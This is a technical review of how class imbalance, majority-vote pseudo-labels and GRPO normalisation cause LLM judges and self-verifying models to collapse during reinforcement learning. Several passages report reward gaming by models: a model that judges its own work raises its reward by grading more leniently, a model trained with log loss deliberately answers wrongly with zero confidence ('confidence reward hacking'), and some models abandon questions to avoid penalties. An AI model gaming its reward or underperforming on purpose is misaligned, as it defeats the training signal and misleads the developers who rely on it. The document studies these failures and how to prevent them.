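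Choosing a new threshold with labels from eight of the new videos raised accuracy to 0.865, and the ideal threshold reached 0.868, but always answering "not ready" scores 0.869. Ben-Ami and colleagues report the same pattern in all seven of their test sets where the base rate had moved away from one half. New thresholds recovered most of the lost accuracy, but even an ideal threshold beat the constant answer by at most 0.028. On five balanced test sets, the original threshold was already nearly ideal, and refitting it on eight videos slightly reduced accuracy.

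They found the scores more useful without a threshold. For each question, they took the answer the model had given at the window with the highest readiness score. With probes trained on other videos from the same dataset, this gave 67.6% and 64.7% correct answers on two datasets, compared with 60.6% and 54.0% when they chose the window where the model was most confident.

When the class of interest is rare, a judge that never flags anything has high accuracy but an F1 of zero, so F1 leaves more room for improvement. In *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) looked for expressions of human values in single sentences, where most values are rare. Tuning the thresholds raised the average F1 on one pair of categories from 0.41 to 0.57.

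The broadest test is by Musayev (2026), in *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail*. It covers 45 classification tasks and four families of model, and chooses each cut on data used neither for training nor for the final test. Tuning the cut raised F1 by 0.059 on average and helped in 138 of 180 combinations of task and model. The gain depended on the degree of imbalance:

| Majority cases per minority case | Average change in F1 from tuning |
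|---|---|
| under 5 | −0.009 |
| 5–15 | +0.045 |
| 15–40 | +0.120 |
| 40–100 | +0.100 |
| over 100 | +0.045 |

Musayev suggests that gains shrink at extreme imbalance because there are too few minority examples to set the threshold reliably, but the study doesn't test this. Thirty of the tasks are synthetic and the other fifteen come from only three sources, so the exact position of the peak is tentative.

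The default threshold can work well even under extreme imbalance. On a dataset of card payments with 577 legitimate transactions for every fraudulent one, one of Musayev's models had an F1 of 0.861 at the default threshold and 0.859 after tuning. Its AUROC was 0.973, so the evidence was strong enough to overcome the base rate. Across the 45 tasks, though, this kind of model gained more from tuning than any other kind.

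Musayev also expected tuning to help most where the scores were badly calibrated, meaning that they didn't match the observed frequencies, but there was almost no relationship (a correlation of −0.09). This makes sense because even perfectly calibrated scores can need tuning. Guo and colleagues point out that the cut that maximises F1 for such scores is half the best achievable F1, so it is never above 0.5 and often well below it. If the best achievable F1 is 0.6, for example, the right cut is 0.3.

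### When tuning is enough

Tuning the threshold is enough when the scores already rank answers well, missing minority cases matters enough to justify the extra false alarms, and there are enough labelled minority examples to set the threshold. Very few labels may be needed. Across 31 benchmarks, Guo and colleagues found a median F1 of 0.706 at a threshold of 0.5, 0.793 with a threshold fitted on ten labelled examples, and 0.822 with one fitted on half of the data and tested on the other half. Some labels do seem necessary, since a standard method that estimates the base rate from the scores alone lowered the median to 0.690 or less.

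Much of the improvement came from four benchmarks on which Jev ranked items well but rarely flagged any. On the eight benchmarks with the most trustworthy labels, the median F1 fell from 0.721 with a threshold of 0.5 to 0.694 with a fitted threshold.

On four of the 31 benchmarks, the fitted threshold did no better than flagging everything. In these benchmarks, 70% to 94% of the examples were failures, and each had only 7 to 27 non-failures. Low AUROC did not explain every case. On a benchmark of gender bias in workplace scenes, Jev had an AUROC of 0.886, but the fitted threshold had an F1 of 0.880, compared with 0.914 for flagging everything. Flagging everything had a high F1 because 37 of the 44 examples were failures, so it caught every failure with only seven false positives.

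On six other benchmarks, the fitted threshold performed worse than a threshold of 0.5. The largest drop, from 0.706 to 0.550, was on a privacy benchmark with 18 violations among 98 examples. That looks like overfitting, but a shortage of failures can't explain all six drops, because one benchmark had 102 failures among 298 examples and still fell from 0.741 to 0.697. Musayev recommends always tuning the threshold, arguing that little is lost when tuning doesn't help. These results suggest checking the new threshold on separate data first.

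A threshold chosen from only a few minority examples can mislead. Suppose a developer has five known errors and sets the threshold just above the highest-scoring one, so that the judge appears to catch every error. On new data it will miss one error in six on average, whatever the distribution of scores, because a new error is as likely as any of the other five to have the highest score of the six. In the Gaussian example, a typical threshold chosen this way would also reject more than half of the correct answers.

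Tuning the threshold also requires scores that differ between right and wrong answers. If a 0/1 reward has pushed a judge's probability of saying "correct" to 0.99999 on every answer, there may be no usable difference left.

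## What changes when the model's own samples supply the labels?

The labels in the earlier examples were mostly correct and stayed the same throughout training, but labels that come from a model's own samples can be wrong and can change during training. If a judge trains alongside the generator, the share of positives changes as the generator learns. If there is no answer key, the labels have to come from the model, usually by majority vote, so they repeat its most common mistakes. When one model both answers and judges, it can get more reward by changing its verdicts or its labels, without answering any better.

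### The base rate moves as the generator improves

In *CoVerRL*, Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained three small language models to solve maths problems and judge their own solutions. The table shows how often one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, solved test problems on its first attempt before and after training. It also shows the highest accuracy the model could have reached as a judge by giving every attempt the same verdict.

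| Test | Solved before | Solved after | Best constant verdict before | Best constant verdict after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 50.1% | 76.8% | "correct", 50.1% | "correct", 76.8% |
| AMC | 25.5% | 47.6% | "incorrect", 74.5% | "incorrect", 52.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 5.2% | 14.6% | "incorrect", 94.8% | "incorrect", 85.4% |

As the generator improves, the labels go from balanced to imbalanced on the easiest test and become more balanced on the two harder ones. A developer who checks the base rate only once, before training, can therefore underestimate or overestimate the later imbalance. These are test problems, so they only suggest how the mix of training labels would have changed.

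In the Gaussian example, the most accurate rule catches 69% of errors when π is 0.50 and 24% when π is 0.77, although the judge's evidence is equally good in both cases.

The base rate of correct answers can also cross one half during training. While most answers are wrong, a 0/1 reward pushes a blind judge towards "incorrect". Once most answers are right, the push reverses, but it is very weak for a judge that has already settled on "incorrect". Such a judge can keep answering "incorrect" for a long time, even though that verdict is now usually wrong.

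The errors a judge sees can also change as the generator improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a judge working without reference answers went from rejecting 68% of wrong answers to only 17% as the generator got stronger. If that also happens during training, wrong answers get harder to detect just as correct answers become more common, and both changes make it harder for the judge to do better than always answering "correct". The study was not a reinforcement learning experiment, though, and a judge that keeps learning may be able to keep up. With Pan and colleagues' method, one model's judge went from rejecting about 22% of errors to nearly 50%, while the share of correct answers it wrongly rejected stayed at about 5%.

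### Majority votes repeat the model's mistakes

Without an answer key, a developer can sample several answers to a question and treat the most common one as correct. Answers that match it get a positive pseudo-label and the rest get a negative one. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) trains a generator this way, with a reward of 1 for every answer that matches the most common one.

These rewards can be much more accurate than the labels behind them. At the start of one TTRL run that Gupta and Joshi describe, only 37% of the majority answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. For example, suppose all ten samples for a question are wrong, three of them agree, and the other seven all differ. The pseudo-label is wrong, so three samples wrongly earn a reward, but the other seven correctly earn nothing. If training then makes the model more consistent and nine samples give that same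 wrong answer, the pseudo-label hasn't changed, but nine of the ten rewards are now wrong.

Training makes the model more consistent because the reward measures agreement. Pan and colleagues call the result the consensus trap. When they ran TTRL on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, pseudo-label accuracy stayed at about 70%, while reward accuracy fell from nearly 95% to about 80%.

Gupta and Joshi report two other runs that went much further wrong. In one, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within roughly 260 steps. In the other, the share of correct answers fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. The measured reward rose in both. The method can work well on small sets of questions. For example, it raised one model's score on AIME 2024 from 12.9 to 40.2.

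When a judge learns from majority votes, agreement among the generator's samples also inflates the apparent base rate. The majority answer to a question is at least as common as the correct one, so the share of positive pseudo-labels can't be lower than the generator's true accuracy, and it can be far higher. Suppose a generator gives its majority answer 95% of the time on every question, and the majority is right on 70% of questions. Then 95% of the pseudo-labels are positive, though only about two thirds of the answers are correct. A judge that always says "correct" would get 95% of the maximum reward. If the generator agreed with itself completely, that judge would get the full reward no matter how many questions the generator got wrong.

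The pattern in the errors also matters. Suppose that each label flipped at random with probability e, where e is below one half. An answer with probability p(x) of being correct would then get a positive label with probability

e + (1 − 2e) p(x)

This is above one half exactly when p(x) is, so the best verdict on every answer would stay the same, and the judge would only learn more slowly. A majority vote, by contrast, repeatedly mislabels the same popular mistake, so an answer containing it has a p(x) near zero but gets a positive label nearly every time. The judge then gets more reward for accepting such answers, and more data of the same kind reinforces this behavior.

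Pan and colleagues tried to remove bad labels in TTRL by dropping questions on which the samples disagreed, using minimum majority shares of 0.1 and 0.2. The labels were more accurate at first, but the advantage faded as the model's answers converged, because its confident mistakes also passed the filter.

A little outside information seems to help more. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, true labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random. In another, the majority answer counted only if the proof checker Lean confirmed it. Each of three models trained this way averaged about the same score across nine benchmarks as it did when trained with true labels (35.40 against 35.56 in one case). According to the survey, methods with no outside signal can delay collapse, but they can't correct a consensus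 that is systematically wrong.

### A judge that came to reject everything

Pan and colleagues' own method has no outside signal either. It relies on the model's judgment to catch errors that the majority vote misses. For each question, the method samples 32 answers from the model and finds the majority answer. The model then judges up to eight of the samples that match it, and training skips the question unless the model judges more than half of them correct.

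For the remaining questions, the judge trains on equal numbers of verdicts about the majority answer and the least common answer. It earns a reward for calling the first correct or the second incorrect. The paper also argues mathematically that this balance makes the training resemble learning from preferences. Whenever a verdict is "incorrect", the model writes six revised solutions, which earn a reward if they match the majority. GRPO trains the model on all of these outputs together. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the accuracy of the pseudo-labels rose from 75% to 88%.

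Pan and colleagues compared this with a simpler combination based on PAG, an existing method in which a model answers, judges its own answer, and revises it only if the verdict is "incorrect". PAG normally uses true labels, but they replaced these with majority votes and did not balance the votes.

On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the judge ended up rejecting nearly everything, with its true positive rate falling to near zero and its true negative rate rising to nearly 100%. The model's final accuracy, which counts any revisions, fell from about 0.45 to nearly zero. The accuracy of its first attempts then collapsed too and did not recover.

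Pan and colleagues attribute this to a difference in variety. Solutions that reach the majority answer tend to use similar reasoning, while the others go wrong in many different ways. They argue that without balanced sampling, the model overfits to the features of the negatives and can no longer recognise a correct solution. They may be right, but they don't test this explanation separately. It also isn't obvious why variety should have this effect, since a class whose members all look alike is often easier to recognise.

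The labels were probably not very lopsided at first, either. Before training, this model solved 42.7% of MATH500 on the first attempt. On questions of that difficulty, at least 42.7% of the pseudo-labels would be positive, so a judge that always said "incorrect" would earn at most 57.3% of the maximum reward. That is a much weaker incentive than in *Critique to Verify*, where the same constant verdict earned about 75%. The incentive could have grown later if the model's answers became worse and more varied, because fewer of them would match the majority answer and "incorrect" would become the right verdict on most of them.

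The model must also have become much worse at revising, because a constant verdict alone can't explain the loss of accuracy. If the judge rejects every answer, the model revises every answer. Final accuracy would have stayed roughly the same if those revisions had been as good as the first attempts.

The comparison doesn't isolate class imbalance as the cause. The working method balances the verdicts, but it also uses GRPO instead of PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization). PPO trains a second network to estimate the expected reward, while GRPO uses a group's average. Pan and colleagues credit both changes. Their method also filters out doubtful questions, which the baseline does not. Separating these effects would require runs of PPO with balanced labels and GRPO with unbalanced labels, but their ablations include neither. *Critique to Verify* gives better evidence about balance, because the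 collapse went away when Yang and colleagues balanced the training data.

### Stock verdicts

Balanced labels did not prevent a different failure, in which the judge's responses shrank to stock sentences such as "The answer is correct" and "The answer is wrong". In most of their experiments, Pan and colleagues let the judge work through a solution before giving its verdict. When they turned off this extended reasoning on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the average response fell from over 500 tokens to almost nothing within 100 training steps.

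The judge can still choose between the two sentences, so this isn't constant-output collapse, but it was less accurate than the reasoning judge throughout training. A judge that doesn't work through a solution has less evidence about it, so the likelihood ratios are closer to 1 and fewer answers justify departing from the majority verdict. On unbalanced data, losing the reasoning could therefore make a constant verdict nearly optimal for a previously useful judge, though Pan and colleagues didn't test that combination.

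### Raising the reward by grading more leniently

The always-yes collapse that Dash and colleagues describe did not depend on imbalanced labels. The model's IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps while it graded its own responses against a checklist for each prompt. If a prompt asks for three bullet points, a mention of Paris and no use of the word "travel", a response that meets two of these requirements receives about two thirds of the reward.

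A blind judge shows why imbalance is unnecessary. With true labels, the gradient on its logit is (2π − 1) q(1 − q), where q is its probability of saying "yes". But if its own verdict is the reward, it simply earns q. Should training adjust the verdicts to increase that reward, the gradient is

q(1 − q)

The factor 2π − 1 has disappeared, so the push is towards "yes" at every base rate, even when half or none of the responses are good. This is reward inflation, and balancing the data would not stop it.

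Dash and colleagues give two causes. First, a model is likely to be overconfident about the kinds of response it tends to write, so its errors as a judge are concentrated on those responses, where they do the most harm. Second, because the model uses the same parameters to write and to judge, an update can raise the reward either by improving the responses or by making the judge more lenient, and the reward does not favour the first.

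Another run suggests that the shared parameters were the main cause of the collapse. With the untrained model as a fixed judge, the generator's IFEval score barely changed and was 73.8% after 200 steps. This judge started with the same biases but couldn't become more lenient. The run was half as long as the one that collapsed, so this evidence is only suggestive. With GPT-OSS-20B, a separate and stronger model, as the judge, the score rose to 82.4% after 200 steps.

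To make self-judging work, Dash and colleagues add several safeguards:

- The model judges each checklist item several times, which makes the reward less noisy.
- The judge also trains on "gold" examples, for which the right verdict is known.
- It trains on recent responses from the generator as well. An item counts as met if at least 75% of the repeated verdicts are "yes" and as failed if at most 37.5% are. Training ignores the items in between.
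- A penalty discourages "yes" verdicts on items that got at least one "yes" in a response that failed the checklist overall.

The penalty excludes responses that passed every item, to avoid teaching the judge to reject good work. Its weight still needs to be chosen carefully. With gold examples and three verdicts per item, the IFEval score after 100 steps was 74.8% with a penalty weight of 0.5 and 75.6% with a weight of 0.1. Adding the generator's recent responses raised the score to 76.3%, and using eight verdicts per item raised it to 77.0%.

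The best version gained about three points, far less than training with a separate judge. It also ran for only 100 steps, while the collapse without safeguards took place over 400, so it is unclear how long the safeguards would keep working. The gold examples also give the judge a standard that the model can't change. Dash and colleagues list the need for these examples as a limitation.

### Raising the reward by answering wrongly

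A model can exploit a reward even when the labels are true, because it chooses its own answers and so has some control over the labels they get. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer a question and state their confidence c that the answer is right, and graded the answers with an answer key or a fixed matching rule. One reward they tested was pure log loss, which gives a reward of ln c for a correct answer and ln(1 − c) for an incorrect one.

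This is cross-entropy with the sign reversed. For a judge that assesses other people's answers, it rewards accurate forecasts. But suppose the model can also choose what to answer. If its answer has probability p of being correct and it reports c = p honestly, it expects to earn

p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

This is −0.693 when p is 0.5 and −0.325 when p is 0.9. It approaches its maximum of zero only as p approaches 0 or 1. A model can rarely guarantee a correct answer, but it can easily write nonsense that is certain to be wrong. Nonsense with a stated confidence of zero therefore scores higher on average than an attempt with a 90% chance of success.

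This happened in training. On BigMath, a large set of maths problems, Qwen 2.5 (3B) Instruct had an accuracy of 25.0% and an average confidence of about 95% before reinforcement learning. Training with log loss reduced its accuracy to 0.01% and its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0.70 to 0.005. The remaining error came from the scoring, which counts a stated confidence of 0 as 0.5/101, or about 0.005. With a plain 0/1 reward for correct answers, the same model reached an accuracy of 67.4%. On DeepMath, a harder set, log loss left the model with an accuracy of 0.03% or less at every level of difficulty.

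In effect, the model drove its own base rate to zero and then gave the constant forecast that fits it. A separate judge couldn't do this, since it has no say in the answers. (*$V_1$* has to guard against a related loop, in which the solver writes empty solutions.)

Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking, and they work out which rewards rule it out. Let f(c) be the reward for a correct answer and g(c) the reward for an incorrect one. They want an honest report of confidence to be the best report, and a better chance of being correct never to lower the expected reward. For smooth rewards, they prove that both hold at every level of confidence exactly when

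f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c ≤ 0 for every c between 0 and 1, and f(0) ≥ g(0)

where f(0) and g(0) are the limits as c approaches zero. The first part takes care of honesty. If h(c) is the common value of the two fractions, the expected reward changes with c at the rate (c − p)h(c). As h(c) is never positive, raising c towards p never lowers the reward, and going past p never increases it.

The second part removes the incentive to answer incorrectly. For a model that reports honestly, the expected reward changes with p at the rate f(p) − g(p), so the reward for a correct answer must be at least as high as the reward for an incorrect one at the same confidence. The first part ensures that f never falls and g never rises as confidence grows, so it is enough to check this at zero confidence. Log loss fails this check because, as confidence approaches zero, the penalty for an incorrect answer approaches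 zero while the penalty for a correct one grows without limit.

A simple reward that passes is 1 − (1 − c)² for a correct answer and −c² for an incorrect one, where c is the model's stated confidence. This gives one point for a correct answer and subtracts the Brier penalty, which is the squared error of the forecast. Both rewards are zero when c is zero. If c equals the model's probability p of being correct, the expected reward is p², which rises whenever the model's answers become more accurate.

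The size of the penalty matters, though. If the Brier penalty is twice as large, an honest model's expected reward is p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half. The model does better to give up on any question it is more likely to get wrong than right. If the penalty is log loss instead, with one point for correctness, it does better to give up whenever p is below about 0.65.

Tan and colleagues tested these rewards on a reading task after randomly removing some source texts. Easy questions still had both relevant texts, medium ones had one, and hard ones had neither. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 (3B) Instruct after training.

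| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and doubled Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Log loss only | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

With the doubled penalty, accuracy fell by about a sixth on the easy questions and by more than half on the hard ones, as expected if the model stops answering when it is unlikely to be right. This damage can be hard to notice because, as Tan and colleagues point out, overall accuracy may still rise during training if the model gets better at the questions it does answer.

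An incentive to fail doesn't always have this effect. On the hard BigMath problems, the model trained on correctness alone was right only 32.3% of the time, so the doubled penalty should have made many of them worth abandoning. Yet accuracy with that penalty was almost the same, at 31.9%. Tan and colleagues leave open when models learn to exploit the incentive. Their condition also assumes that the labels are correct. If the labels came from a majority vote, the condition would only ensure that the model could not gain by disagreeing with the majority, even where the majority was wrong.

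## Does comparing answers within a group, as GRPO does, prevent the collapse?

GRPO scores each output against the other outputs for the same prompt. This doesn't prevent the collapse, which happens while the verdicts within a group still vary. Each of these groups pushes the judge towards the right verdict for the answer being judged, so if most answers in the training data are correct, most groups push it towards saying "correct". Once every output in a group gives the same verdict, they all earn the same reward and none has an advantage over the others.

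### The GRPO advantage

For each prompt, GRPO samples G outputs and gives each one a reward r. The *advantage* of an output is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

The advantage replaces the reward in the policy gradient. Most versions also clip the update to limit how far one step can move a token's probability, and many add a KL penalty.

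*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the advantage formula for binary rewards. If k of the G outputs are right, each right output has an advantage of √((G − k)/k) and each wrong one has −√(k/(G − k)). With six right out of eight, these are about 0.58 and −1.73. The advantages in a group always sum to zero, and in this example the six right outputs total about 3.46 and the two wrong ones about −3.46.

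If all the outputs are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group is uninformative. For independent outputs that are each right with probability p, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, give the probability of this as

p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Chance that each output is right | Uninformative, G = 8 | Uninformative, G = 16 | Uninformative, G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | under 0.01% | about 0% |
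| 0.75 | 10.0% | 1.0% | about 0% |
| 0.9 | 43.0% | 18.5% | 0.1% |
| 0.99 | 92.3% | 85.1% | 52.6% |
| 0.999 | 99.2% | 98.4% | 93.8% |

Swapping p and 1 − p leaves the figures unchanged. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, note that the chance of an informative group is highest at p = ½ and is about Gp when p is small.

Uninformative groups are common. On DAPO-MATH, a hard set of maths problems, Agrawal and colleagues found that a model with 1.5 billion parameters earned no reward on 82.9% of prompts before training and 78.2% after one pass through the data. On the easier MATH set, the share fell from 45.6% to 39.9%.

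### Comparing answers and comparing verdicts

When GRPO trains a generator, each group contains different answers to one question, and the rewards show which answers were better. When it trains a judge, the prompt already includes the answer, and the group contains several verdicts on it. Because each group covers only one answer, GRPO never compares a correct answer with an incorrect one within a group. The answer has one true label, so every verdict of "correct" in the group earns the same reward.

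Take again the blind judge, which says "correct" with probability q whatever the answer. In a large group about a correct answer, a share q of the verdicts earn 1, so the mean reward is q and the standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)). A "correct" verdict has an advantage of √((1 − q)/q), and an "incorrect" verdict has −√(q/(1 − q)). A small increase in the logit of q raises the log-probability of "correct" by 1 − q times as much and lowers that of "incorrect" by q times as much. The average push on the logit is therefore

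q × √((1 − q)/q) × (1 − q) + (1 − q) × √(q/(1 − q)) × q = √(q(1 − q))

For an incorrect answer the push has the same size and the opposite sign. A share π of the groups are about correct answers and a share 1 − π are about incorrect ones, so the net push is

(2π − 1) √(q(1 − q))

Without groups, the push was (2π − 1) q(1 − q). Comparing answers within a group doesn't change its direction, which still depends only on whether most answers are correct. In a large group, subtracting the mean doesn't change the average push, but dividing by the standard deviation makes it stronger, by a factor of 2 at q = 0.5 and about 10 at q = 0.99. With the same step size, a blind judge goes from giving each verdict half the time to giving the majority verdict 99% of the time in less than a fifth as many steps.

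Groups are small in practice, but their size doesn't change the direction of the push. If k is the number of "correct" verdicts in a group of G, the exact push is (2π − 1) times the average of √(k(G − k))/G. For G = 8 and q = 0.99, that average is 0.026. The corresponding factor is 0.0995 in a very large group and 0.0099 without groups.

Most of this push comes from a few groups. At q = 0.99 and G = 8, only about 7.7% of groups are informative, meaning that they contain both verdicts. If such a judge assesses the 1,000 answers, of which 900 are correct, about 77 groups are informative. Roughly 70 of those are about correct answers and push the judge further towards "correct", while 8 are about errors and push it back.

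The other 923 groups have no effect through the reward. A KL penalty, if there is one, still acts on them, and Agrawal and colleagues warn that this can make a generator drift or unlearn on hard prompts. For a collapsed judge, the penalty may help slightly. A developer could easily misread the training log, though, because about 83% of groups are entirely right, 9% are entirely wrong and 8% are mixed, and a capable model would produce the same split on an easy dataset.

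For a judge that reads the answer, the same calculation gives a push of (2p(x) − 1) √(q(x)(1 − q(x))), where p(x) is the answer's chance of being correct. The best verdict on each answer is therefore the same as without groups.

Normalisation helps a judge recover from a collapse that the evidence doesn't justify. For an answer with p(x) = 0.05 and a judge that says "correct" 99% of the time, the average correction is −0.023 with groups of eight, compared with −0.009 without groups. But the corrections are large and infrequent, because only about one in 13 groups for such an answer contains an "incorrect" verdict to reward. If training goes through the data only a few times, most errors will never produce a correction.

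In *CoVerRL*, Pan and colleagues credited part of their judge's stability to replacing PPO with GRPO. The switch may have helped in other ways, but subtracting each group's average reward would not have cancelled the base rate's push toward the more common answer.

### A classifier that collapsed under GRPO

The most direct evidence comes from *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter language model to read a long document, write out its reasoning and end with a class label. The reward was +1 for a correct label and −1 for a wrong one, which gives the same advantages in GRPO as rewards of 1 and 0.

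They worked with three datasets. ContractNLI asks whether a contract supports a claim, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. ICLR Review asks whether a conference accepted a paper, given its reviews. MIMIC contains hospital discharge summaries, and the model has to predict whether the patient will return to hospital, as 22% did. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers sampled eight outputs for each training example:

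| Dataset | All eight wrong | Mixed | All eight right |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContractNLI | 5.3% | 18.8% | 75.8% |
| ICLR Review | 8.6% | 21.9% | 69.5% |
| MIMIC | 14.6% | 28.5% | 57.0% |

On the conference reviews, only 21.9% of examples were informative, partly because the model had already learned from most of the examples in an earlier supervised stage.

A developer can't estimate these shares by putting the average success rate into the formula. On ICLR Review, the average must lie between 72% and 89%. If every example had the same success rate, at most 38% of groups would be uninformative, but the measured share was 78%. The model gets most examples nearly always right or nearly always wrong, so a developer has to apply the formula to each example separately. Even that may underestimate the share. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) cites a finding that groups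 with binary rewards are uninformative more often than independent sampling would predict.

Zhou and colleagues then trained one version that discarded uninformative groups but ignored class when choosing examples. On MIMIC, it predicted a return to hospital for only 6% of patients. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, was 0.586, down from 0.620 before reinforcement learning. A version with the same settings but balanced classes reached 0.652. They ran each version only once, but the gap is large.

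The collapse may have been the result of successful optimisation. The balanced version had a balanced accuracy of 0.642, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.70 in the Gaussian model. With scores of that quality and a 22% base rate, the most accurate rule would predict a return for only about 3% of patients. By this rough estimate, a model that predicts a return for 6% of patients is close to the rule that earns the most reward.

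Imbalance alone didn't cause it, either. The rarest class in ContractNLI makes up 11% of the data, yet the version without balancing did slightly better there (0.857 against 0.851). The model's predictions were much more accurate on contracts than on patients, so it probably had evidence strong enough to outweigh the class frequencies. (ContractNLI also has three classes, which makes the comparison less direct.)

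### Balance first, then filter

The method that worked is balanced dynamic GRPO, or BD-GRPO. It has two steps:

1. Draw candidates separately from each class, about six times as many as the batch needs, and sample eight outputs for each.
2. Discard the uninformative groups and keep the same number of survivors from each class. For MIMIC, that meant eight patients who returned and eight who didn't. If a class has too few survivors, fill its places with random examples from that class.

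Balancing the batch without filtering doesn't balance the gradient, because one class can have more informative groups than the other. Suppose the model is right 99% of the time about patients who don't return and 50% of the time about those who do. In a batch with eight patients of each kind, an average of 0.6 groups are informative for those who don't return, compared with 7.9 for those who do. Nearly the whole update then favours predicting a return, and once the model has shifted far enough, the imbalance reverses. Zhou and colleagues report that their model swung between over-predicting one class and the other.

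It still did fairly well on MIMIC, with a macro-F1 of 0.645, but BD-GRPO reached its best performance three to five times as fast across the three datasets. Balancing seems to have prevented the collapse, and filtering mainly sped up training.

Filtering without balancing can make the collapse worse. *Dataset Mismatch Matters in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes the usual method, dynamic sampling, which discards groups whose rewards are all identical and samples more prompts until the batch is full. For a nearly collapsed blind judge with G = 8, almost every remaining group contains seven verdicts one way and one the other. Each such group pushes with a strength of √7/8, or 0.33, however close q is to 1. With π = 0.9, the net push towards "correct" stays at about 0.26. Without filtering, it falls to 0.02 by q = 0.99, because a growing number of groups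 are uninformative, and this slows the collapse. Dynamic sampling prevents that slowdown for as long as the developer can generate the extra samples.

Zhang and colleagues also describe methods that save computation by avoiding prompts whose recent groups were all uninformative. A nearly collapsed judge usually gives the same verdict throughout a group, whether the answer it is judging is right or wrong, so these methods would give it fewer chances to reject the errors it keeps accepting.

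Another approach is to make uninformative groups informative. When a generator fails every attempt at a question, Xia and colleagues have a second model read a failed attempt and write a hint, and the generator tries again with the hint. This doesn't transfer well to a judge with two possible verdicts. If the judge nearly always says "correct" and gets a hint only when all its verdicts are wrong, it can tell from the presence of a hint alone that the right verdict is "incorrect". It could learn to reject whenever it sees a hint and still accept everything without one.

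### Rare successes and lucky guesses

GRPO gives rare successes a large advantage. If one output in 16 is right, its advantage is √15, or about 3.87, while in a group where half the outputs are right, each right output has an advantage of 1. This usually helps a generator working on open-ended problems, since a rare right answer tends to come from a rare piece of good reasoning.

The hazard is that the answer may be a lucky guess. On a question with four options, a model that guesses at random gets 4 out of 16 right on average. A group with one right answer has done worse than that, but the one success still gets an advantage of 3.87. Wang and colleagues call the part of the signal that comes from guessing the *spurious advantage*. If a model reasons its way to the answer with probability r and otherwise guesses among m options, the share of its right answers that come from reasoning is

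r / (r + (1 − r)/m)

A judge's verdict has only two options, so guessing matters even more. If a judge can work out the verdict for 20% of answers and guesses at random on the rest, it is right 60% of the time, but only a third of its right verdicts come from reasoning. GRPO reinforces the critiques that accompany lucky guesses just as strongly as those that reason correctly.

Wang and colleagues propose SignBalance, which gives every right output the same advantage, c, and every wrong output −c times the ratio of right to wrong outputs, so that the advantages still sum to zero. With a half-billion-parameter model, the average score on eight maths tests was 36.6%, compared with 34.2% for GRPO and 36.3% for DAPO, a GRPO variant with looser clipping and dynamic sampling. The score on SAT-Math, a multiple-choice test, rose from 65.6% to 71.9%. (All reported scores on that test are multiples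 of 1/64, so the gain seems to be four questions.) On MATH-500, which has open-ended answers, the score was three points lower than with GRPO. With a larger model, the average rose by about one point.

SignBalance would probably be a bad choice for a judge. If a group of eight has seven "correct" verdicts and one "incorrect", GRPO pushes towards the right verdict equally hard whether the answer is correct or not. SignBalance pushes towards "correct" by 7c/8 if the answer is correct, but towards "incorrect" by only c/8 if it is an error. A blind judge that already favours one verdict would therefore move further towards it even on balanced data. Wang and colleagues didn't train a judge, so this is a prediction from their formula. It suggests that the extra weight GRPO gives rare successes, which can mislead a generator, helps a nearly collapsed judge recover.

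### DisCO and the resemblance to AUROC

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *DisCO*, rewrite GRPO's objective in a form that looks much like AUROC maximisation. For a question that the model answers correctly with probability p, and leaving out the KL penalty, GRPO maximises

√(p(1 − p)) × (average score of right outputs − average score of wrong outputs)

AUROC and GRPO both reward a model for ranking correct outputs above wrong ones, using a score that rises with an output's probability under the model being trained. AUROC counts how often a correct output outscores a wrong one, while GRPO uses the size of the gap between their scores.

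GRPO's comparison within a group doesn't by itself protect a judge from collapse. AUROC compares a correct answer with an incorrect one, so a constant judge scores only one half. GRPO instead compares right and wrong verdicts on the same answer. A judge that says "correct" more often makes the right verdict more likely relative to the wrong one on every correct answer, and 90% of answers in the running example are correct. It can do this without getting any better at telling correct answers from errors.

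The factor √(p(1 − p)) weights questions by difficulty. It is 0.5 for a question the model answers correctly half the time, 0.3 at p = 0.1 or 0.9, and 0.1 at p = 0.01 or 0.99. A rare success still gets a large advantage. If one output in 16 is right, its advantage is 3.87, but the 15 wrong ones get only −0.26 each, so the average size of the advantages is about half that in an evenly split group.

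Li and colleagues regard this weight as a flaw because GRPO partly wastes the chance to learn from one success in ten attempts. Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, has a weight of p(1 − p). They write that this lessens the bias without removing it, but the bias is greater relative to each method's maximum weight. A question with p = 0.1 gets 60% of the maximum under GRPO and 36% under Dr. GRPO.

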